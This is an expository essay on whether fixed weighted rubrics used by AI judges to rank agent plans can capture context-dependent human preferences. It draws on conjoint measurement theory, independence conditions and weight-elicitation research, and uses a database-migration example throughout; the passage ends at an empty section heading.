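# Can a Fixed Rubric Represent Human Preferences When the Importance of Each Criterion Depends on Context?

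## How a weighted rubric ranks an agent's plans

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics, and developers of AI systems now use them to score what language models produce. In a weighted rubric, each criterion has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts towards the total. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say that criteria should be explicit, organised, checkable and independent of one another. Independence is a strong requirement, meaning that a judge can mark one criterion without looking at the rest.

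An AI agent can use a weighted rubric to choose what to do next. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a code editor or a calendar. The agent drafts several plans for a task, a judge scores each one against the rubric, and the agent carries out the plan with the highest total. A procedure that orders candidate plans this way is called a reranker. Its order may differ from the order a person would prefer, because people often care more about a criterion in some circumstances than in others.

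### From several plans to one

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes two broad ways to use extra computation on a task. A model can keep revising a single line of work, or it can produce several candidates and leave the choice to a verifier, a procedure that scores each one. The second way is worthwhile because checking a candidate usually takes less computation than producing another.

*GRASP* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) scores plans directly. The system proposes two to four strategies for a task and writes one plan for each. A language model acting as a judge then scores each plan from 0 to 100 for feasibility and for keeping to the task's constraints, and the system proceeds with the highest-scoring plan. The judge reads each plan in a separate context window, without seeing the others, so that mistakes in one plan cannot bias the scoring of another.

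The judge in that system gives one overall mark, which hides any weights behind it. A weighted rubric makes the weights explicit by having the judge assess one plan against one criterion at a time. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare three ways to get these verdicts from a model: asking for a yes or no, comparing the probabilities the model gives to the words "Yes" and "No", and training a small classifier on the model's internal activations. They took their reference verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4o and audited 100 responses by hand. The auditors agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of the decisions, weighted by importance, and most disagreements concerned softer qualities such as completeness and clarity.

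The next step is arithmetic. For a plan *p* and a rubric with *K* criteria, the total is

$$S(p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, v_k(p)$$

where $v_k(p)$ is the plan's score on criterion *k* and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, use this formula with scores of 0 or 1 for each criterion; other systems allow degrees in between. The reranker computes *S* for every plan and picks the largest.

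*Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) calls this routine "score-then-select" and contrasts it with showing a judge all the candidates together and asking for the best. Showing them together can lead to anchoring, where seeing one candidate affects how the judge evaluates the next.

### Plans A and B

Suppose a company wants to move its customer database to a new server. Under plan A, the agent stops the service for a night, copies the data and switches to the new server. The job is finished by morning, but going back would be slow and would lose whatever customers had entered since the switch. Under plan B, the agent runs the old and new databases side by side for several weeks and gradually shifts traffic to the new one. This takes far longer, but the company can return to the old server at almost any point.

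A judge scores both plans from 0 to 10 on two criteria, speed and ease of reversal. Plan A gets (8, 4) and plan B gets (4, 8). With a weight of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on ease of reversal, the totals are:

- Plan A: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4
- Plan B: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6

The agent carries out A. If the weights are swapped and the plans stay the same, the totals swap too, and B wins by 6.4 to 5.6. More generally, if *w* is the weight on speed, A leads B by 8*w* − 4 points, so A wins only when *w* is above one half.

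These weights also set the trade-off between the criteria. With weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for ease of reversal, one extra point of speed makes up for losing 1.5 points on ease of reversal. This trade-off is the same whether the plan starts from a 2 or a 9 on either criterion, and whatever other plans the agent has drafted.

Weights don't affect which of two plans ranks higher when one is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one, a relation that decision analysts call dominance. A plan scoring (8, 8) would beat both A and B under any positive weights. Weights can also seem unimportant in averages over many plans. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) scored plans from 14 language models on seven measures, with weights learned from human preferences, and then tried equal and random weights. The top models stayed at the top and only some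 in the middle changed places, probably because a model that writes good plans does well on most of the measures. But a reranker chooses between a few plans for one task, and those plans may well differ in just the way that A and B do.

Many systems nonetheless give every criterion the same weight. Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about the capital of France. Under equal weights, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing outscores the plain correct one. They instead have a language model compare the importance of the criteria two at a time, and they calculate the weights from those comparisons. They give the model the user's request and the rubric but none of the candidate answers, and they apply the same weights to every candidate.

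### What the tests of working systems measured

*ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) builds a full system around the weighted sum. A manager model questions a stakeholder, the party whose preferences count, and writes a rubric for the task. Worker models use that rubric as guidance when they attempt the task. Ordinary code checks some criteria, such as whether a required file exists, and AI judges check the others. In the "best-of-eight" setting, the workers make eight attempts and the system keeps the one with the highest rubric total.

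The tasks came from GDPVal, a benchmark of realistic office work that produces spreadsheets, documents and charts. Masters and colleagues kept 219 tasks, trained the manager on 175 and tested it on the other 44. Experts had written a "gold" rubric for each task, with roughly nine to twelve criteria covering basic compliance, correctness and quality. The mean returns on the 44 test tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

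| Source of the rubric | One attempt | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Manager trained on examples | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Manager trained further by reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Experts | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In the first row, the manager picked among the eight attempts by its overall impression, and the extra attempts brought no gain. With the best learned rubric, they brought a gain of 0.12. In this design, the rubric is used both to guide the workers, who read it before they start, and to select among their attempts. The column for one attempt shows the effect of the guidance alone, because there is nothing to select. That effect was 0.04 for the same learned rubric, so most of the rubric's advantage appeared only when the system had several attempts to rank.

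Masters and colleagues calculated the return, which they call the stakeholder's true utility, from the experts' gold rubrics. No person ranked the finished work. The 0.81 in the last row is the expert rubric's score for work that the same rubric had guided and selected. The 0.74 means that one weighted sum, learned from questions and answers, came close to another. If the experts judged reports in some way that no weighted sum can express, the gold rubrics had already left out that part of their judgment before the experiment started, and the table would look the same.

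Masters and colleagues defend gold rubrics by proving that scores, choices between pairs and full rankings would all lead, under suitable training, to the same ordering of outputs, so using gold rubrics loses no generality. But the proof assumes rather than shows that a single underlying utility is reflected in every method of asking. They acknowledge that this requires complete and transitive preferences, meaning that the stakeholder can compare any two outputs and that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. When preferences shift with context, people's answers may not reflect a single utility.

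In software, a rubric's rankings can be checked against independent tests. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had a model inspect a code repository and write a rubric for fixing a particular bug, with weights from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have). A coding agent then produced 16 candidate fixes, and an AI judge marked each criterion as met or unmet. Across 500 problems, the fix with the highest weighted average passed the hidden software tests 54.2% of the time. Random choice among the 16 would have given 39.6% and perfect choice 65.6%, so the rubric closed a little over half of the gap. This is good evidence that a weighted rubric can pick out better work, but weaker evidence about preferences, because the tests check only whether the code behaves correctly. Plans A and B would both move the database correctly, and the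 choice between them depends on which risks the company would rather take.

The experiments by Yang and colleagues come closer to that kind of choice. They used six collections of paired answers, with the preferred answer in each pair labeled, and checked how often the weighted total ranked that answer first. Depending on the collection, it did so for 58% to 81% of pairs with equal weights and 61% to 82% with the weights they developed, compared with 50% for guessing. The improvement was small but appeared in all six collections. The cause of the remaining errors is hard to determine. The judge may have misread an answer, the rubric may have left something out, or the label may reflect a preference that no single set of weights reproduces.

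### Four meanings of "context"

Researchers use "context" to mean different things. In a 1992 article on consumer choice, Simonson and Tversky noted in a footnote that some writers mean only the set of options on offer, while others include other features of the situation. For a reranker, it helps to separate four meanings, because each could violate a different assumption behind a fixed rubric.

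Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 may suit a test database that nobody uses at night, but if the database held a hospital's patient records, the same engineer would probably put ease of reversal first. One list of criteria with one set of weights therefore doesn't suit every task. Developers can write a new rubric for each task, as Masters and colleagues do. *AdaRubric* (2026) also takes this approach, using a language model to choose both the criteria and the weights from the task description. But each rubric still applies the same weights to every plan for its task.

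How much one criterion matters can depend on how the plan scores on another. For example, the database rubric might have a third criterion, whether the plan includes a check for corrupted records. An easy way to undo the plan's changes is worth much less if the engineer would never learn that something had gone wrong. A plain sum can't represent this because it assumes that each criterion adds its own amount regardless of the others. People's preferences fit that assumption only under independence conditions that decision analysts have worked out. Setting new weights for each task doesn't solve the problem, since two plans for the same task can differ in whether they include the check. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) handles some of these cases by treating one criterion as a prerequisite and reducing the credit for criteria that depend on it when it isn't met. The method doesn't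 cover criteria that can substitute for each other, such as two alternative backups.

**The other plans on offer.** Suppose the agent drafts a third plan, slightly worse than A on both speed and ease of reversal. The formula still gives A 6.4 and B 5.6, but people's preference between A and B may change. *Context-Dependent Preferences*, by Tversky and Simonson, reviews evidence that the appeal of one option relative to another often depends on whether a third is present, and that adding an option can even raise the market share of one already in the set. The best-known examples are the attraction and compromise effects. This evidence challenges the formula's assumption that a plan's value depends on that plan alone. Srivastava and colleagues deliberately build the same assumption into their procedure by hiding the other plans from the judge of each one.

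**The way someone puts the question.** An engineer choosing between the two plans might pick A but name a higher price for B when asked what each would be worth to the company. Such answers would violate procedural invariance, which Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) describe as the principle that the order of preference should be the same whatever method is used to elicit it. They cite evidence that this does not always hold. Unlike the other three meanings, this casts doubt on the idea that a person has one set of weights for a given choice, which a good enough questionnaire could recover. AI judges have a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues report research in which small changes to a rubric's wording changed judges' safety verdicts, even though the behaviour being judged was the same.

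The last two meanings can interact. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* concerns a case where the surrounding options sway people's choices more than the prices they name. A developer who checks a reranker by asking people to price each plan could therefore conclude that the other plans hardly affect people's preferences, then find that the same people disagree with the ranking when they have to choose.

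## When preferences can be written as a weighted sum

Conjoint measurement is the mathematical theory of when someone could reproduce a ranking of many-sided objects by adding up one number for each side. Economists and psychologists developed it in the early 1960s, and decision analysts soon took it up. An analyst who uses it starts with a person's ranking and looks for numbers that fit. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, a survey of these methods for decisions with several criteria, give the central place to the additive value function. A person's preferences have one if there is a function $f_k$ for each criterion such that, for any two plans *x* and *y*,

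$$x \succsim y \iff \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x_k) \ \ge\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(y_k)$$

Here $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as", and $x_k$ is plan *x*'s level on criterion *k*. A rubric's weighted total is the special case where each $f_k$ is the judge's score multiplied by a constant weight.

### Preferential independence

Suppose two plans agree on some criteria and differ on the rest. In a sum, the terms for the shared levels are equal on both sides and cancel, so they can't affect which plan ranks higher. A group of criteria has the corresponding property, preferential independence, if a person's ranking of plans that differ only within that group stays the same whatever levels the other criteria have. To test for it, an analyst asks someone to choose between two such plans, changes one of the shared criteria to the same new level in both plans, and asks again. If the choice flips, no additive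 value function fits their preferences.

The condition is often plausible for a single criterion. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) gives the example of buyers who want higher quality whatever the product's other features. The condition is stricter for two or more criteria together, because the trade-offs among them must also stay the same.

The database move shows the difference if the check for corrupted records is added as a third criterion. An engineer may always want more of each criterion, yet prefer the reversible plan B when both plans include the check and the faster plan A when neither does. These preferences pass every test of a single criterion but fail the test of speed and ease of reversal as a pair.

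Preferences satisfy mutual preferential independence when every group of criteria is preferentially independent of the remaining criteria. Ten criteria form 1,022 such groups, so testing them all in an interview would take a long time. If the criteria are finely graded, though, an interviewer only needs to test the nine pairs that join one chosen criterion to each of the others.

### From independence to a sum

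Independence is necessary for an additive value function and, surprisingly, nearly sufficient. The economist Gerard Debreu proved one version of this result in 1960, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (online edition 2013), and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey gave an algebraic treatment in 1964. Bouyssou and Pirlot state a version that requires at least three criteria to matter, meaning that a change in each one alone would affect some preference. If a person's preferences also meet a technical condition called restricted solvability, an additive value function exists exactly when those preferences are complete, transitive and mutually preferentially independent and satisfy a further technical condition, the Archimedean one.

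The proof also shows how to find the functions. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a consultant choosing an office. One office has a 20-minute commute and is close to 70% of the consultant's clients. The analyst asks what share of nearby clients would make up for a commute of 25 minutes, and the consultant answers 78%. The analyst then starts from 20 minutes and 78%, asks the same question, and gets the answer 88%. Both increases in client access made up for the same five minutes, so the step from 70 to 78 must be worth as much as the step from 78 to 88. By repeating the question, the analyst builds a scale for client access in steps of equal value. The analyst can then use one of those steps as the unit for measuring the value of commuting time.

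The procedure relies on each of the theorem's conditions. Independence ensures that five minutes of commuting have the same value at every level of client access. Restricted solvability ensures that an exact match exists. If one level of a criterion makes a plan better than its rival and another makes it worse, some level in between makes the two equally good. This condition doesn't require that every drawback can be offset. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example, a firm may refuse to invest in cocaine however high the profit. The Archimedean condition ensures that a finite number of steps is enough to reach any level.

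If an engineer values the smallest gain in safety above any gain in speed, the procedure fails on a continuous scale because no gain in speed can match a gain in safety. But if the rubric uses whole-number scores from 0 to 10, a weighted sum can still produce the engineer's ranking, as long as the weight on safety is more than ten times the weight on speed.

With just two criteria, the theorem also needs the Thomsen condition. If the steps on each scale are numbered from a common starting point, (1, 2) means one step up on the first criterion and two on the second. The matching questions already established that (0, 3) ties with (1, 2), and (3, 0) with (2, 1). In a sum, all four plans would total 3 and have to tie, but nothing yet guarantees that (1, 2) ties with (2, 1). The Thomsen condition guarantees this tie by requiring that if (2, 0) ties with (0, 2), and (1, 0) with (0, 1), then (2,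 1) ties with (1, 2), and likewise for any other levels that form the same pattern.

A third criterion makes this assumption unnecessary. The two plans are now (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), and the analyst finds a step on the third criterion that is worth the same as a step on either of the others. Under independence, the analyst can exchange a step on one criterion for a step on another, whatever the level of the remaining criterion. Exchanging one step of the first criterion for one of the third turns (2, 1, 0) into (1, 1, 1), and exchanging one step of the second for one of the third turns (1, 2, 0) into the same plan. Since both plans tie with (1, 1, 1), they tie with each other.

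Debreu assumed that the levels of each criterion form a continuum. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, argued for the algebraic approach instead. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) partly verifies Wakker's later version of the theorem in the proof checker Lean, deriving it from the structural conditions and one further input that is assumed rather than proved.

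### Additive but not linear

The theorem guarantees a sum, but its terms need not be linear. In the consultant's answers, eight percentage points of client access at the lower end were worth as much as ten points further up, so the term for client access is curved. A rubric that multiplies the raw percentage by a constant weight can't represent this curve.

A rubric that transforms scores before adding them can select a plan that no linear rubric would. Suppose an agent has three plans that score (10, 1), (1, 10) and (5, 5) on speed and ease of reversal, with weight *w* on speed and 1 − *w* on ease of reversal. Their totals are 1 + 9*w*, 10 − 9*w* and 5. The balanced plan beats the first only if *w* is below 4/9 and the second only if *w* is above 5/9. No weight meets both conditions, so a linear rubric never selects the balanced plan, even though neither of the others beats it on both criteria.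 If the rubric instead adds the square roots of the scores, the balanced plan wins with 2√5, or about 4.47, while the other two each get √10 + 1, or about 4.16.

Suppose an analyst assumes a linear rubric and asks an engineer to compare these plans two at a time. The engineer prefers (5, 5) to (10, 1), which implies a weight on speed below 0.44, and also prefers (5, 5) to (1, 10), which implies a weight above 0.56. The analyst could conclude that the importance of speed changed between two questions about the same task, even though one additive function, the sum of the square roots of the scores, fits both answers. With square roots, going from 1 to 2 on a criterion adds 0.41 to the total and going from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16, so an extra point counts for more when a plan scores low on that criterion.

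Even a rule that multiplies scores can be additive in this sense. Suppose an engineer ranks plans by speed times ease of reversal. If all scores are positive, adding the logarithms of the two scores gives the same ranking, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms and a larger positive number has a larger logarithm. This works even though ease of reversal seems to change the weight of speed, since an extra point of speed adds 2 to the product for a plan that scores 2 on reversal and 8 for a plan that scores 8.

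An additive function can represent preferences even when the apparent weight of a criterion varies with its own level or with the level of the criterion it trades against. But if changing a level that both options share reverses the preference, no additive function works, because rescaling the total can't undo the reversal. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), which presents a theory of how people choose between options with several attributes, makes a similar distinction between linear and additive models. The more general additive version replaces the linearity axiom with two others.

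Curvature is the easier problem for the developer of a reranker, because the judge can still score each criterion separately and the program can convert the scores before adding them.

### Plans with uncertain outcomes

So far each plan has had one known outcome. Adding the logarithms of the scores and multiplying the scores rank such plans the same way, but Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that the two methods are no longer equivalent when someone has to compute expected utilities. If one plan is certain to score (6, 6) and another has an even chance of (10, 10) or (1, 1), multiplying favors the risky plan, whose average product is 50.5, against 36 for the safe one. Adding natural logarithms favors the safe plan, with an average sum of 3.6 against 2.3 for the risky one.

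For gambles, an additive formula requires a stronger condition, additive independence. Peter Fishburn did much of the early work on it, and the standard account is a 1976 book by Keeney and Raiffa, which first circulated as a working paper, Raiffa and Keeney (1975), *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*. The test uses two gambles, each with 50-50 odds. Applied to the database move, they might be:

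- Gamble 1: the move turns out either fast and easy to reverse (8, 8) or slow and hard to reverse (4, 4).
- Gamble 2: it turns out either fast and hard to reverse (8, 4) or slow and easy to reverse (4, 8).

In both gambles, speed has an even chance of being 8 or 4, and so does ease of reversal. The gambles differ only in which levels occur together. Additive independence requires the person to be indifferent between these two gambles, and between any others that give each criterion the same probabilities. The weighted sum from the database example, with 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on ease of reversal, gives both gambles an expected total of 6.

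Many people would not be indifferent. An engineer who especially wants to avoid a move that is both slow and hard to undo will choose Gamble 2, which always gives a move that is either fast or easy to undo. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) gives the opposite example of someone who values being both healthy and wealthy more than the separate values of health and wealth would suggest. Both people's preferences can still satisfy preferential independence. The engineer can prefer more speed at every level of reversibility and more reversibility at every level of speed, and a sum can rank the four outcomes correctly when each is certain. Additive independence implies preferential independence, but the engineer's preferences show that the converse is false.

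A weaker condition, mutual utility independence, allows for such feelings about combinations. It requires that a person's preferences among gambles on any group of criteria stay the same whatever fixed levels the other criteria have. For two criteria, as *An information theory for preferences* sets out, the utility function then has the form

$$u(x, y) = k_x u_x(x) + k_y u_y(y) + (1 - k_x - k_y)\, u_x(x)\, u_y(y)$$

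where $u_x$ and $u_y$ run from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The constant $k_x$ is the utility of a plan that is best on *x* and worst on *y*. Suppose the engineer regards (8, 4) for certain as equal to a 70% chance of (8, 8) with a 30% chance of (4, 4), and regards (4, 8) as equal to a 60% chance of the same prize. Then $k_x$ is 0.7, $k_y$ is 0.6 and the coefficient on the product is −0.3. Gamble 2 has an expected utility of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for Gamble 1. A positive coefficient would represent the person who wants health and wealth together. If the constants add up to exactly 1, the product term disappears and the function is additive.

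The same condition gives a multiplicative form for any number of criteria:

$$1 + k\,u(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \bigl(1 + k\,k_i\,u_i(x_i)\bigr)$$

With three or more criteria, an analyst can show that the utility function is either additive or multiplicative without testing every gamble. It must take one of these forms if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent when outcomes are certain, and if preferences over gambles on just one criterion don't depend on the levels of the others. In the multiplicative form, a single extra constant *k* determines all the interactions, and the formula becomes additive as *k* approaches zero.

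A reranker needs additive independence when plans have uncertain outcomes and it adds up each criterion's expected score, but not when it compares plans by their known features. A judge who estimated expected speed and expected ease of reversal separately would score both gambles (6, 6), and no formula applied to those scores could tell the gambles apart. To distinguish them, the system has to calculate the utility of each possible outcome as a whole before averaging.

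### Pass/fail rubrics

Many AI rubrics have items that a plan either passes or fails. The matching procedure doesn't work on these items because they have no intermediate levels that would make two plans equally preferred. Mutual preferential independence therefore doesn't guarantee that a weighted sum can represent the preferences, however many items the rubric has.

A pass/fail rubric treats each plan as the set of items it passes, so a person's preferences amount to a ranking of these sets. Independence means that if one set ranks above another, it still does when the same new items are added to both. Positive weights fit the ranking if the higher-ranked set always has the larger total weight.

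Mathematicians first studied this problem in terms of probability, with events in place of rubric items. Bruno de Finetti asked whether every ranking of events by likelihood that satisfies the cancelling rule agrees with some assignment of probabilities. In 1959, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that suitable weights always exist for up to four items but may not exist for five.

Maclagan's *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n* gives an example that starts from weights of 7, 10, 16, 20 and 22. In a rubric for the database move, these could be the weights for keeping a log (7), notifying users (10), staying within budget (16), rehearsing on a copy (20) and making a full backup (22). A plan that only rehearses then beats a plan that only keeps a log and notifies users, by 20 to 17. Suppose the engineer reverses this preference, and also reverses it when both plans stay within budget,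 make a backup or do both. The new ranking still satisfies independence, but four of its comparisons are enough to show that no weights fit it.

| Items passed by the preferred plan | Items passed by the other plan |
|---|---|
| log, notice | rehearsal |
| log, rehearsal | notice, budget |
| notice, rehearsal | log, backup |
| budget, backup | log, notice, rehearsal |

If weights could represent these preferences, the left side of each row would have a higher total than the right, and so would the left column as a whole. But both columns contain log, notice and rehearsal twice each, and budget and backup once each, so their totals are equal under any weights.

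The cancellation condition, which Dana Scott put into its usual form in 1964, forbids every clash of this type. It requires that, in any list of comparisons where each item appears equally often on the left and on the right, the left side can't be at least as good in every comparison and strictly better in one. Edelman, Gvozdeva and Slinko (2011), in *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders*, use this condition to state the theorem of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg that, given independence, weights exist if and only if the ranking satisfies the condition for lists of every length. Independence already rules out clashes in lists of two or three comparisons, so the shortest new clash has four, as in the table.

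When a rubric has more items, a clash can involve more comparisons. Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, showed that for six items it is enough to check for clashes among at most five different comparisons. For seven items, they constructed rankings that have a clash among seven comparisons but none among six or fewer.

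The same difficulty arises sooner in rubrics with only a few grades per criterion. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a ranking of nine options on two criteria with three levels each that satisfies independence but has no additive value function. If the options are plans rated on speed and ease of reversal, the person prefers fast and hard to reverse over slow and easy, slow and moderate over medium and hard, and medium and easy over fast and moderate. Each level of each criterion appears once among the preferred plans and once among the rejected ones, so both groups would have the same total in a sum, and the three preferences can't all hold. For two criteria with five levels each, *A Basic Set of Cancellation Violating Sequences for Finite Two-Dimensional Non-Additive Measurement* (Ng, 2023) gives the simplest set of conditions that detects every such ranking.

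A developer can check for these clashes with linear programming, a standard method that Bouyssou and Pirlot recommend. Each stated preference is a linear inequality in the unknown weights, and the method either finds weights that satisfy all the inequalities or establishes that there are none. The developer needs only the comparisons people have made, so nobody has to rank all 1,024 possible results of a ten-item rubric.

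The theorem establishes that some rankings satisfy independence and still contain a clash of this sort, but it's not clear how often people hold such rankings. The consequences at five items are also limited. Edelman and colleagues note that every five-item ranking of this kind has weights that "almost agree" with it, meaning they may produce ties but never put the worse plan ahead. For the altered ranking above, weights of 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 tie the two sides in all four rows of the table and reverse none of the engineer's preferences. At six items, such weights are no longer guaranteed to exist.

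### Asking for approval

Failures of simple independence are easier to find. A rubric for an AI agent might include the item "asks a person for approval before acting". Asking improves a plan that would permanently delete customer records, but it makes a plan that would only rename a temporary file worse, because it interrupts someone without any benefit.

Let *a* be the value of asking and *n* the value of not asking, and let *r* and *t* be the values of the risky and the trivial action. To favor asking when the action is risky, an additive function needs *r* + *a* > *r* + *n*, so *a* > *n*. To favor not asking when the action is trivial, it needs *t* + *n* > *t* + *a*, so *n* > *a*. No numbers satisfy both. Taking square roots or logarithms doesn't help, because asking still gets only one value on any scale. Two comparisons are enough for a contradiction here, whereas the five-item ranking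 needed four.

*Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem* (2018) studies the same pattern in referendums with several yes-or-no questions. It calls a question separable for a voter if the voter's preference on it doesn't depend on the outcomes of the others. Approval isn't separable from the kind of action the agent will take. The multiplicative formula for gambles also fails here, because it assumes utility independence, which rules out this kind of preference reversal. This differs from the case of the missing check for corrupted records, where ease of reversal became less valuable but never harmful.

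When preferences violate independence, one response is to change the rubric's criteria and keep the weighted sum. Bouyssou and Pirlot mention diners who want red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so their preference between wines depends on the main course. They report that many authors attribute almost all such violations to a poor choice of attributes. The remedy for the meal would be to add a criterion for how well the wine suits the food. The agent's rubric would similarly need an item such as "asks for approval when, and only when, an action is irreversible". Passing this item is always better than failing it, so the reversal disappears.

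Two criteria that each pass the independence test alone can still fail it as a pair. Suppose speed is added as a criterion, and one plan scores 4 on speed and handles approval correctly, while another scores 8 and handles it wrongly. If the action is irreversible, the engineer will choose the slower plan, because the faster one deletes records without permission. If the action is trivial, the engineer may well choose the faster one, whose only fault is a needless question. The trade-off between speed and correct approval depends on whether the action is reversible, so the pair fails the test.

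Splitting the item solves this version of the problem. One item can require that the agent take no irreversible action without approval, and another that it ask no needless questions. With a large weight on the first and a small weight on the second, a weighted sum again fits the engineer's choices. But the judge must now look at both the action and the request to mark either item, which weakens the separation between criteria that Chen and colleagues recommend in their survey of rubrics.

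A rubric with a separate item for every combination of features could fit any ranking, so the claim that preferences are additive would not rule out any ranking. Such a rubric would also need 1,024 items for just ten yes-or-no features. Rewriting a rubric to account for interactions between features is practical when only a few interactions matter and the rubric's author can identify them before the agent drafts its plans.

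## What a weight measures and how the question changes it

Even when a weighted sum can represent someone's preferences, an analyst still has to find the weights. The question "How important is safety, from 0 to 100?" has no definite answer. For example, suppose a company is choosing a plan for moving a database. If every plan has a negligible risk of losing data, safety should hardly affect the choice, however much the company cares about its data. But safety may determine the choice if one plan has a one-in-ten chance of losing everything.

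The weights in a sum set an exchange rate between criteria, such as the 1.5 points of reversal for one point of speed in the database example. This rate depends on the units used to score each criterion. If the judge starts marking speed out of 100 instead of 10, the weight on speed has to shrink to a tenth of its size, relative to the other weight, to keep the same ranking. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* states that weights must be proportional to the value of a one-unit change on each criterion.

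*Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP* (Schoner, 1991) illustrates the problem with a buyer who values houses by adding up amounts for location, size and condition. One house gets 20 for location and 5 for size, and another gets 4 and 10. Location seems four times as important as size in the first house, but size seems two and a half times as important as location in the second, even though the buyer's values are additive and never change. Schoner concludes that weights are only scaling factors that put the criteria into common units, and that nobody can say in the abstract whether location or size matters more.

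### Swing weighting

Decision analysts usually deal with this by putting the range into the question. A swing weight, as Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, defines it, reflects how much the change from worst to best on one criterion matters compared with the same change on the others. For the database move, an analyst could proceed like this:

1. List the worst and best level of each criterion. Suppose the move takes between six weeks and one night, returning to the old server takes between two days and ten minutes, and the cost is between $50,000 and $10,000.
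2. Ask the engineer to imagine a plan with the worst level of everything.
3. Ask which criterion the engineer would raise to its best level first. If the answer is the length of the move, that swing gets 100 points.
4. Ask how much each other swing is worth by comparison. Suppose the engineer gives 60 points to the faster return and 40 to the lower cost.
5. Divide each number by the total of 200, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

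The engineer can test these answers with another choice. The two smaller swings add up to 100 points, so the engineer should be indifferent between a plan that is best only on the length of the move and a plan that is best on everything else. If one plan looks clearly better, the points need revising.

Now suppose all the plans cost between $10,000 and $20,000. The swing in cost is a quarter of what it was, so if every dollar counts the same, it gets 10 points instead of 40. The weights become 0.59, 0.35 and 0.06, although the engineer cares about money as much as before.

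### How far people adjust

Several researchers have tested whether people make this adjustment by varying the range of a criterion and comparing the weights people give. They often report the results as a range sensitivity index, which is 1 if the weights change as much as the theory requires and 0 if they don't change at all.

*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) tested two methods of measuring weights: asking people directly for the ratio between weights, and estimating the weights by regression. People adjusted their weights too little to the attribute ranges under both methods, though the shortfall was smaller with regression. Monat gives the study's index values as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

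Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments on three methods of eliciting weights. Direct ratings of importance barely responded to the range, with an index of 0.12 according to Monat. The index was 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions, like the ones the consultant answered about commuting time and client access. Fischer's explanation is that the more a question makes people compare values across criteria, the more they take the range into account.

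People who ignore the stated range may be thinking of one they already know, such as the range of rents in their own city. Monat describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron that fit this idea. The range had no effect on the weights in five of them, but it affected them considerably in the sixth, which used arbitrary scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew. If so, a rating of importance may be sensible for some range, but the analyst doesn't know which one. Asking people about their intuitive range doesn't seem to help much, since von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on it were no better than the others.

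Adjusting weights only partly for the range can change a decision. Monat imagines a buyer who puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the most expensive is clearly the best on everything except price. If the analyst scales each criterion so that the worst car gets 0 and the best gets 10, a $200 difference counts for the full 0.7. The cheapest car wins with 7.0 points, and the most expensive comes last with 3.0. With weights fully adjusted for the range, the most expensive car beats the cheapest by 8.2 to 1.8. Monat also calculates the weights at an index of 0.62, the level Fischer measured for swing weighting, and the cheapest car still wins, by 5.1 to 4.9.

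Monat's solution is to fix the price scale instead of stretching it to fit the cars on the list. The buyer sets its ends from experience, say at $14,000 and $20,000, which prevents the $200 mistake. Monat also argues that plain importance ratings are then enough, and that swing weights would correct for the range twice. That doesn't follow. If the buyer widened the scale from $6,000 to $12,000, the difference between any two cars' price scores would halve, and the weight on price would have to double relative to the others to compensate. A fixed scale keeps the exchange rate between price and the other criteria constant, but the buyer still has to choose weights that make that rate right.

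Many AI rubrics use the kind of weight that performed worst in these experiments. For example, Raghavendra and colleagues turned the labels "must have" and "nice to have", which are direct ratings of importance, into weights for coding rubrics. A pass/fail item does have a range, from failing to passing, but its wording may leave that range vague. A plan could fail "handles errors properly" by omitting a log message or by losing a day's orders.

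### When the plans set the scale

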